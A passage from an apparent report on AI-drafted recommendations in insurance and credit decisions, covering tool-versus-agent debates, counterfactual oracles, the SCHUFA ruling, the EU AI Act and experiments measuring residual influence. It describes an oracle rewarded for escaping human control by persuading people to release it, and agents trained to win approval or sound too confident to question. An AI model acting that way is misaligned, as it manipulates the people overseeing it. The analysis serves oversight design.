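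In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's probable results and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky argued that the tool is not instructed to maximise anything in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user.

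If a £20,000 settlement scored almost as well as a £30,000 one, Karnofsky's tool would show the handler both. A draft that recommends only "settle for £30,000" does not fit that description.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way because practically all existing software could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that a car doesn't ask its driver to approve a new fuel mix, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. Developers leave people out wherever getting human advice isn't worthwhile. The AI Security Institute found that tools for taking action now make up most of the downloads, which fits Yudkowsky's account better.

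Yudkowsky's main objection concerned the report to the user, which looks like the safest step. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Nobody can read that, so a program has to select what to tell the user, and its designers need a rule for selecting. Yudkowsky thought that any such rule, written out formally, would involve predicting how each possible explanation would affect the user's beliefs.

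One of Karnofsky's readers gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the disease is incurable and death is near, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The death technically meets the request, since it ends the disease at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. A rule that favoured good outcomes over accurate predictions could also go wrong, because the program might choose a false statement that leads the user to a good result.

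The two men were discussing imaginary systems much more capable than a claims agent, but a version of the problem could arise in the insurance office. If the insurer trained its agent on which drafts the handlers approve, training would favour wording that gets approved, whether or not the figure is right. The agent would still be a tool in the sense that it cannot pay anyone.

Advice can influence people even when the rule behind it is sound. A route planner that follows Karnofsky's instructions exactly can still send thousands of drivers down the same road. Yudkowsky admitted he had made little progress in describing precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

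### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

In the same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an "oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions. They concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky complained that they treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box with aims of its own, whereas his tool would have no such aims.

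In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to design an oracle that would be safe even under pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that the oracle's reward is highest if it escapes human control, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

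1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random process then decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

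One suitable reward for the erased cases is −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error. Its average value is

−Var(F) − (mean of F − o)²

The oracle cannot affect the first term, the variance of F, so it does best by making the second term zero. It therefore answers with the mean of F in the cases that count:

o = 𝔼[F | E]

This is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. An answer that would manipulate its readers gets no extra reward, because the oracle is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads the answer.

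Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 on its own, and for which the network predicted 6, therefore made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

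The network learned only from the erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones people read.

An oracle scored on the read episodes would score better by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because people had read it. The counterfactual design removes the reward for such a forecast, but people reading the honest prediction of 6 still raised the company's profit by 1.8.

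A claims agent's drafts can influence handlers even when the agent isn't rewarded for it. Suppose the insurer scores each draft by how close it is to the final settlement. If the agent recommends £30,000 and the handler copies it, the draft gets a perfect score. Now suppose the insurer hides one draft in fifty from handlers and scores the agent only on those claims. If a handler working alone settles one of them for £20,000, the agent loses marks for recommending £30,000. The agent now gains nothing when handlers copy its drafts, but a handler who reads the next one may still anchor on the figure, because anchoring doesn't depend on why the agent chose it.

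The new scoring rule also has a fault. If handlers working alone tend to miss physiotherapy invoices, the agent would lose marks for including them and learn to leave them out. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the general point that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread answers are scored. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased unread.

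A second oracle can also defeat the design. If the first oracle's answer is erased and users ask another oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on how people will react to the second oracle's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on how the model represents the counterfactual internally, which its developers may not control.

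People want warnings to influence what happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes its predictions will make themselves false. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its warning. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the system's model of the world, so users never lose a real answer.

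Armstrong and O'Rourke also think that, when an oracle's answers are always read, the worst questions are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Its answer is then more than advice, because the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The handler is formally free to refuse a draft that recommends settling for £30,000. By this standard, the draft still determines the settlement if the handler would otherwise have paid £20,000, but only describes it if the handler would have paid £30,000 anyway.

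### A credit score in Hesse

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a company that made the same argument as Premise 3. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other firms scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong.

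SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Hesse state data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

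Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender made the decision, SCHUFA had no duties under this article.

The Court held on 7 December 2023 that producing the score was itself such a decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

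People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The lender might owe it to her but could not provide it, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

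SCHUFA had also objected that the questions could not affect the case, partly because it had already erased the score. The Court took the case anyway. Erasing the score had partly restored SCHUFA's database, but it had not given OQ the loan.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. An automated decision is lawful if a contract with the person requires it, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to contest the result and get a human to intervene.

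In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the outcome but finds the test hard to apply. The same score counts as a decision if one bank refuses everyone below a threshold, but may not if another bank treats it as one factor among several. Yet a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating all credit agencies' scores as decisions, and points to a US law that requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however they are later used.

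It is unclear how far the ruling applies to an insurer that runs its own claims agent. The Court worried about a gap because three parties were involved and the one that decided could not explain the score. An insurer that both runs the agent and pays the claim cannot say that another company holds the explanation, unless the agent's supplier refuses to explain the model. But the Court's reasoning about almost automatic refusal would apply equally well within one company.

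### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by what its provider built it to do. It imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the relevant uses in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that values injury claims may fall outside it. An agent that helps an official decide who gets a public benefit is more clearly covered.

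Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that meets any one of four conditions, on the grounds that it doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission explains these conditions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and says they must be interpreted narrowly.

| Condition for exemption | Use that could qualify | Use that would not |
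|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing finished eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the applicant |

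The last row rules out most of what people call draft recommendations. According to the European Commission, a system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role, so its work is not preparatory. A provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because the Act already requires human oversight of systems in that category. Under these rules, the official's freedom to reject the draft would not make the agent exempt.

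An AI system may be exempt if it tidies the wording after an official has decided an application, but probably not if it writes the decision first and the official tidies the wording. The finished documents might be identical, but only in the first case did the official form a judgement before seeing the system's output.

Two further rules stop providers from avoiding the test. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of their lives from personal data. Providers also can't avoid the test by dividing a recommendation among several harmless-looking agents, one to sort, one to summarise and one to rank, because the Commission would assess their combined effect on the decision.

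The claim that a recommendation is decisive goes too far as a statement of fact, since the Dutch clinicians described earlier threw away or rewrote most of their drafts. It is easier to defend as a rule for classifying products, because a provider has to classify a system before selling it, when nobody knows how often officials will follow its recommendations. Such a rule avoids Genicot's objection to the SCHUFA test, but it also covers some recommendations that readers mostly ignore.

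The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission published them on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports no formal timetable for adoption. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it updated in October 2026.

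### A score that lenders follow 95% of the time

Suppose a bank's staff see a score that recommends whether to grant each loan. They follow it 95% of the time because, they say, it is usually right.

| Test | What it turns on | Result for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool or agent | Whether the program carries out the action | A tool, even if staff follow it every time |
| Counterfactual oracle | Whether the reward depends on readers' reactions | Depends on how the developer trained it |
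| Describing or determining | What staff would have done without it | Unknown from the 95% |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender draws on it | Probably a decision, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal |
| Draft AI Act guidelines | What the provider intends it for | High-risk, even if staff follow it 5% of the time |

The 95% isn't quite enough to settle the SCHUFA row. Suppose the score recommends approval for 900 of 1,000 applicants and refusal for the other 100. If staff accept every recommended approval but only half of the recommended refusals, they still follow the score 95% of the time. Yet a low score leads to refusal in only half of cases, far from "almost all". A bank that reports only its overall rate of agreement leaves out how often staff follow a recommended refusal, which is the figure that matters most to applicants.

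Under both legal tests, it doesn't matter whether the staff have a good reason to agree with the score. One could object that this penalises accuracy, because staff will follow a better score more often, making it more likely to count as a decision than a poor score they ignore. A lender could even weaken the case against its score by overriding a few low scores at random, which would help nobody.

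The Court's approach makes more sense from OQ's side. An applicant wrongly rejected because of a usually accurate score needs an explanation and a way to contest the result as much as one rejected because of a bad score. She may need them more, since staff who trust the score have less reason to look again. Calling the score a decision assigns responsibility for explaining it without implying that the staff were foolish to follow it.

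### Agreement and dependence

High agreement doesn't by itself show that staff depend on the score, because two competent judges will often agree without consulting each other. Let h be the chance that staff working alone are right, and s the chance that the score is right. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, they agree with probability

hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)

If the bank's staff and the score are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in 90.5% of cases before the staff read the score. Reading it then needs to change only 4.5% of decisions to raise agreement to 95%. If the staff are right only 70% of the time on their own, they would agree with the same score in 68% of cases, so reading it must have changed at least 27% of decisions. The bank would report 95% agreement in both cases. In practice, staff and scores often draw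 on the same information, which would make them agree more often even if the staff never read the score.

The second group of staff clearly depend on the score, and they are probably right to. Collins's defence of following good advice applies to them. To tell sensible reliance from approval by habit, the bank has to look at the 5% of cases where staff depart from the score. Suppose the score is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants.

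| What staff do | Agreement with the score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it every time | 100% | 50 |
| Override 50 recommendations at random | 95% | About 95 |
| Override exactly the 50 that are wrong | 95% | 0 |

In the second row, staff catch only two or three of the mistakes and spoil about 47 good recommendations. They look as independent as the staff in the third row but do worse than if they had never checked. The useful evidence is therefore whether staff override the score more often when it is wrong. Planting errors of the kind Hsu and colleagues suggest would give the bank some cases where it knows the answer.

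A change in the score's accuracy would also help show whether staff follow it because it is usually right, as they say. If the economy changes and the score starts to misjudge a third of applicants, they should follow it less once they can see the results. If they still agree with it 95% of the time a year later, their stated reason no longer explains what they do.

All of these checks depend on being able to tell when the score is wrong, and a bank that follows its score closely may not be able to. It learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, they have little evidence that the low scores are right.

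Armstrong and O'Rourke face the same problem with an oracle that picks which research project to fund. They propose funding both the recommended project and one drawn at random from the list, then comparing them. The bank could similarly lend small amounts to a random sample of applicants whom the score would reject. Some would default, so the bank would have to decide how much it is willing to lose to find out whether its staff are right to trust the score.

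## How to measure whether a draft has been undone

There is no accepted test for whether a draft has been undone once someone has read it. The definition below is a proposal that combines methods psychologists, statisticians and drug regulators already use.

### A proposed definition

A draft is reversible for a given group of readers, variable, time and tolerance if, after someone withdraws it, those readers' results match the results of similar people who never saw it, to within the tolerance. Let Wₜ be the average result at time t among readers after the withdrawal, Nₜ the average at the same time in the never-exposed group, and ε the tolerance. The draft is reversible if

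|Wₜ − Nₜ| ≤ ε

The insurer might ask, for example, whether experienced handlers' average valuation of a back injury, a day after it withdraws the draft, is within £2,000 of the average from experienced handlers who never saw the draft. The answer could be different for new recruits or after six months. It could also depend on how the insurer withdraws the draft, since a one-line email may work less well than a corrected calculation. The insurer should therefore report the withdrawal method and its cost with any result.

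One number can't cover everything that a draft changes, so the insurer should report four results separately.

| Result | What to report | Possible finding for the £30,000 draft |
|---|---|---|
| File | Whether the folder is back in its earlier state | Yes, within a second |
| Judgement | The difference between the withdrawn and never-exposed groups | £2,000 too high on average |
| Record | Which copies remain, who can read them, and why | One in the agent's log, one under a litigation hold |
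| Commitments | Which plans still rely on the figure, and the time and cost of changing them | Reserve corrected in a day, medical appointment lost |

Averaging the four results would let an easily restored file make up for the lost appointment. A surviving copy isn't always a failure, because the insurer may have a legal duty to keep it. An auditor can inspect the file, the record and the commitments, but checking the judgement result requires an experiment.

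### Three groups of handlers

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes a suitable design that psychologists already use to study corrections. One group reads a report containing a false cause, a second reads the same report and then a correction, and a third never sees the false cause.

*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used this design, with about 100 people per group. In the first, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One group read that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, another read this and later a retraction, and a third read something harmless instead. Every group saw some statements retracted, so reading a retraction could not by itself explain a difference between groups. The other two experiments used different accusations.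 The retracted accusation still affected people's impression of John in one experiment, but participants fully discounted it in the other two. An insurer that tests one kind of draft therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

The insurer's version could work like this:

1. The insurer takes a closed claim, removes the names and gives every handler the same papers.
2. Software assigns the handlers to three groups at random.
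3. The never-exposed group works from the papers alone. The exposed group also reads a one-line draft recommending £30,000. The withdrawn group reads the same draft, then learns that the figure came from another claimant's file and has no bearing on this one.
4. All the handlers value the claim once, after the same amount of time, or say that they need more evidence.

The draft has to be one line long because a longer one would give reasons. Reasons about this claim might be worth keeping after the draft is withdrawn, and reasons about another claim would reveal the mix-up too early.

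Handlers give only one figure because repeated questions may change the result. In an earlier study, Mickelberg's team asked for a rating after each statement and found no lasting influence from the retracted information. They suspected that the repeated ratings had focused people on the latest information, the retraction.

The insurer should also ask the withdrawn group afterwards whether they believed the explanation, but keep the sceptics in the main comparison. Without them, the group would no longer be a random selection of handlers, and any difference might come from the kind of person who believes such notices.

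A fourth group could read the notice without having seen the draft, because a notice that says "ignore the £30,000" also reveals the number and might shift their figures by itself. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment that included such a group and tested people with and without a delay. The correction had a much weaker effect among people tested after the delay, which is a reason to measure the handlers' figures more than once, using different handlers each time.

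### Residual influence

Suppose the never-exposed handlers average £20,000, the exposed handlers £25,000 and the withdrawn group £22,000. Residual influence is the share of the draft's effect that remains after the withdrawal:

residual influence = (withdrawn − never exposed) / (exposed − never exposed)

= (22,000 − 20,000) / (25,000 − 20,000) = 0.4

The notice removed 60% of the effect and left 40%. A value of 0 would mean that no average effect remained, and a value of 1 would mean that the notice made no difference. A negative value would mean that handlers overcorrected and ended up below colleagues who never saw the draft. A value above 1 would mean that the notice pushed them further towards £30,000.

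*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses a similar measure, called a retention ratio, to describe how long an effect lasts. It divides the effect 14 days after a conversation with an AI by the effect straight afterwards. The ratio was 1.02, so the effect had not faded.

Persuasion faded much more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or 14% of the original. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5%.

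Nobody withdrew anything in these two studies, so they measure only fading. The insurer's experiment must therefore measure all three groups on the same date. If it compared the withdrawn group's figures after six months with the exposed group's figures on the first day, the apparent effect of the notice would include whatever the handlers had forgotten.

### When the ratio breaks down

The difference between 14% and 5% is too uncertain to show that the AI's influence lasts nearly three times as well. The 95% confidence interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, or about −15% to 26% of their original 7.3-point effect.

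Ratios become much less reliable when the denominator is close to zero, as Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*. In the insurer's experiment, that happens when the draft barely moved the exposed group. The table compares two possible outcomes, each with 400 handlers per group and a within-group standard deviation of £10,000. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and those for the ratio use Fieller's method, which Franz recommends.

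| | Draft with a large effect | Draft with almost no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed − never exposed | £5,000 (£3,600 to £6,400) | £400 (−£1,000 to £1,800) |
| Withdrawn − never exposed | £2,000 (£600 to £3,400) | £300 (−£1,100 to £1,700) |
| Residual influence | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.64) | 0.75 (no value ruled out) |

The second draft looks harder to undo when measured by the ratio, but it left handlers only £300 too high, which could easily be chance. We can't tell from the data what share of the draft's effect remained, because they don't establish that it had an effect.

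A different formula won't fix this. Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits for a ratio can produce intervals that contain the true ratio much less often than their stated confidence level implies. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is finite causes a similar problem, since those cases aren't a fair sample.

Published work has the same problem. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimates that 38.1% of an effect on a liver enzyme passed through one intermediate cause, but the interval runs from −65.6% to 77.1% because the total effect was almost zero. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that such percentages are unstable with fewer than 500 participants and can look large when the underlying effects are too small to matter. In such cases, it suggests reporting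 the effect itself with its interval.

The ratio can also fall just because the draft was more persuasive. If a more persuasive draft moved handlers by £20,000 and £2,000 of that remained after the notice, residual influence would be 0.1 instead of 0.4, but claimants would still get offers £2,000 too high. The insurer should therefore always report the raw difference and its interval, and add the ratio only as a description.

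### Why nobody can observe one reader's reversal

A residual influence of 0.4 could mean that each handler kept 40% of the effect, or that 40% of them ignored the notice and the rest followed it completely. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each handler is in only one group. When a handler in the withdrawn group says £22,000, nobody knows whether the same person would have said £18,000 or £22,000 without the draft.

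Asking the handler for a figure before showing the draft doesn't solve the problem. The handler might have changed that figure on a second look even without seeing the draft, as the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment might have done. Writing down a figure may also make the handler more inclined to defend it, in which case the experiment would be testing a different situation.

Averages can match even if no individual has recovered. Suppose half of the withdrawn group end up £5,000 too high because the draft still influences them, and the other half end up £5,000 too low because they overcorrect. The group's average would be exactly right even though every handler in it was wrong. The insurer should therefore compare the spread of figures in each group as well as the averages.

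A study should also compare how many handlers in each group say they need more evidence. If the draft makes fewer handlers say this, the groups' averages will cover different kinds of handlers.

### Showing that the difference is small enough

If the insurer runs a small trial and finds no statistically significant difference between the withdrawn and never-exposed groups, it can't conclude that its drafts are reversible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this inference one of the most widespread misreadings of statistics. The difference may be tiny, or the trial may have been too small to find it.

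A difference that is not statistically significant can still be substantial. In the last tissue experiment by Vicente and Matute, the warned group's error rate was 15% and the unassisted group's was 6%, but the difference was not significant. The test statistic of 2.08 would have passed the usual 5% threshold on its own, and it fell short only after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. That adjustment protects against false alarms but also makes real differences easier to miss. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 90% interval for the gap of roughly 3 to 15 percentage points.

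To show reversibility, the insurer has to rule out every difference larger than its tolerance. Lakens (2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, in *Equivalence Tests*. If the tolerance is £2,000, one test checks whether the data rule out a difference of £2,000 or higher, and the other checks whether they rule out −£2,000 or lower. The draft passes only if both tests succeed, which means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −£2,000 and £2,000.

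| Handlers per group | Withdrawn − never exposed | 90% interval | Undone to within £2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | £200 | −£1,000 to £1,400 | Yes |
| 50 | £200 | −£3,100 to £3,500 | Unknown |
| 400 | £2,000 | £800 to £3,200 | Unknown, but some influence remains |
| 400 | £4,000 | £2,800 to £5,200 | No |

A draft can also count as undone while still having a real effect. With a tolerance of £5,000, the third row would count as undone, although the handlers' figures are still too high on average.

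The number of handlers the insurer needs depends on what it wants to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of £2,000 with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, given a standard deviation of £10,000, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10,000 / 2,000)² = 392 people

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. To have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is less than £2,000, when there is truly no difference, each group needs about

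2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (10,000 / 2,000)² ≈ 430 people

The first number is smaller here because each test looks in only one direction. The second is larger because both tests have to succeed.

| Tolerance | People per group to show equivalence |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | About 1,710 |
| £2,000 | About 430 |
| £3,000 | About 190 |
| £5,000 | About 70 |

Three groups of 430 make 1,290 handlers, far more than an insurer with fifty can supply. Such an insurer could pool its results with other insurers or choose a claim on which handlers agree more closely. If their figures had a standard deviation of £5,000, 108 per group would be enough for a tolerance of £2,000. But if the spread were the original one and the withdrawal really left £1,000 of influence, the insurer would need about 1,240 per group to show that the remainder was below £2,000.

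Even the experiments about John were small by this standard. According to Lakens, groups of 100 have an 80% chance of ruling out differences larger than about 0.41 standard deviations. In the claims office, that would be £4,100.

The tolerance has to be set before anyone sees the results, since someone who has seen them can pick one that the draft passes. Tomek and colleagues suggest identifying the smallest difference that would change what people do. For the insurer, that might be the amount at which a manager would reopen an offer. No regulator has set a tolerance for drafts, but drug regulators have a fixed one for comparing two versions of a medicine, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

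### Override rates

Most organisations are likely to look at what their software already logs, starting with how often people override the agent, and won't run an experiment with hundreds of handlers.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that an override rate is a poor measure of a recommendation's influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on bail hearings in which a formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half.

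| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, and showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A reader who saw only the second column might wrongly conclude that the recommendation determined three-quarters of the decisions. The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it.

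An acceptance rate can also miss a change in the decision itself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI to prepare a cancellation letter. When the AI did as they asked, 88.3% sent a letter. When it wrote a letter requesting a suspension instead, 86.7% sent one. Of the 60 people in the second group, 45 sent the AI's version and seven sent a cancellation. The researchers asked about intentions only after the letter was sent, so it is unclear how many people noticed the switch.

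Measuring whether people reject the right drafts requires knowing which drafts are wrong. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) does this by giving students four sound and four flawed AI suggestions in a mixed order. A configuration error in the study stopped some students from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers could not use those students' individual choices. Any override log could have a similar gap, for example if an insurer's form makes it hard to record a partial rejection.

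### Hiding drafts at random

The Dane County comparison was possible because the software kept producing recommendations that the judge didn't see. Wang and Baiocchi call such a tool "silently deployed" in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026). An insurer could do the same by hiding one draft in fifty. If the agent writes 10,000 drafts a year, comparing the 200 hidden ones with the 9,800 visible ones is about as precise as comparing two groups of 400, provided the figures vary equally in both comparisons. In practice, figures vary far more between claims than between handlers assessing the same claim, so the insurer would need a larger sample.

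Drafts that a handler saw on earlier cases may still influence cases where the handler sees no draft. In Dane County, only one judge took part, and the case number determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees recommendations for only some cases might ignore them all for the sake of consistency, or learn their pattern and apply it to the other cases. Suppose the agent raises handlers' figures by £5,000 when they see a draft, and habit from earlier drafts raises their figures by £1,000 when they don't. Comparing cases with and without a visible draft would then show an effect of only £4,000 and miss the £1,000 that persists without one.

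Hiding all drafts from some handlers avoids this, as long as their colleagues don't pass the figures on. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice took repeated exposure into account. They propose a design, illustrated with 20 people over five periods, in which some people always have the advice, some never have it, and others start or stop getting it at different times.

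The insurer can then compare people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference the skilling effect. It is the numerator of residual influence, applied to the whole agent instead of to one draft. The insurer can use it to judge whether switching the agent off would return the office to how it was before. If former users are now better at valuing claims than colleagues who never had the agent, the insurer would fail a strict test of reversibility, even though it would welcome the change.

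Large companies can run trials of this kind in a live service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba randomly gave 302 customer service workers an AI agent to supervise, while 345 worked without it. The trial covered 680,676 chats in 17 days. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the trial, which ended the comparison. An insurer that wants to measure effects after six months has to withhold the drafts from some handlers for that long.

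Hidden drafts would also help when the insurer discovers a mistake. Suppose it learns in June that 5% of the year's drafts counted a loss twice. It can use its log to find which hidden drafts had the same mistake. It can then tell the handlers who saw faulty drafts about the mistake, ask them to value those claims again, and compare their figures with those of handlers whose faulty drafts were hidden. This tests a real withdrawal without planting a false figure. But if the insurer hides only 200 drafts a year, about ten of them will contain the mistake, which is too few to show much.

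### Edit distance

Edit distance counts how many changes turn one text into another. Guo and colleagues list it among the common ways to study AI replies to patients. It is easy to collect because software can compare the draft with the final version.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report how much doctors edited AI drafts during a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. In the pilot, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes from these drafts. The software vendor counted each word that a doctor added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the finished note. The median was 9.0%, and doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

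These figures don't show how carefully the doctors read. In a separate check of 356 drafts, doctors found that 5.3% contained errors that risked serious harm. Correcting a dangerous dose changes a single word, but a doctor who dislikes the AI's style may rewrite half the note without correcting the dose. An unedited note may also have needed no edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly notes that overall similarity scores don't show what content changed.

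In the claims office, changing £30,000 to £20,000 is a one-word edit that rejects the whole recommendation. A handler who rewrites the agent's letter in their own words but keeps the £30,000 would make a heavy edit without changing the recommended amount. Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, so the insurer needs to track changes to the figure separately.

The measurement also depends on whoever supplies the data. Because of technical problems at the vendor, Taylor and colleagues had note-level figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, and none from three of the specialties in the pilot.

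### The time and cost of real reversals

The insurer needs a different kind of log for the commitments result. Each time it withdraws a draft, it can record when the handler first read it, when someone found the mistake, when the last person relying on it received the correction, and how much work and money the repair took. The log should separate the delay before discovery from the repair time, because faster corrections won't help much if mistakes go unnoticed for a month.

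Data of this kind are scarce even for the simplest repairs. O'Kane and colleagues found few measures of the work of editing AI-drafted medical notes. In simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. That figure measures the time needed to fix a draft before anyone relies on it and doesn't include the effort of finding a replacement appointment.

A log of reversals also leaves out the mistakes that nobody found and those that were too expensive to undo. If the insurer repairs ten mistakes for £50 each and leaves one in place because the repair would cost £8,000, the average cost of reversal in the log is £50. The log should include known mistakes that the insurer chose not to correct, with the estimated cost of correcting them.

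The insurer could also run drills in which it puts a draft for an invented claim through the office, withdraws it a week later and times how long staff take to find every copy and every plan that uses it. A drill wouldn't measure how hard it is to persuade a real claimant to return money, but it could reveal that the finance team never receives corrections.

### How people could game the measures

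All of these measures become less informative once someone's bonus depends on them.

| Measure | How to improve the number without improving the work | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Change £30,000 to £29,900 | The size of each change, and whether it fixed an error |
| Edit distance | Reword sentences that were already fine | A person reading a sample of the edits |
| Random hiding | Hide drafts only for simple claims, where they matter least | Software that chooses the claims and logs who opens each draft |
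| Time and cost of reversals | Withdraw only the drafts that are easy to correct | A count of known mistakes still in place |
| Equivalence test | Choose a generous tolerance after seeing the data | A tolerance published before the trial |

The agent can also distort a measure. If its developer trains it to reduce edits, it may learn to lower the edit distance by writing more accurate drafts, or merely by writing drafts that sound too confident to question.

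### Consent and privacy

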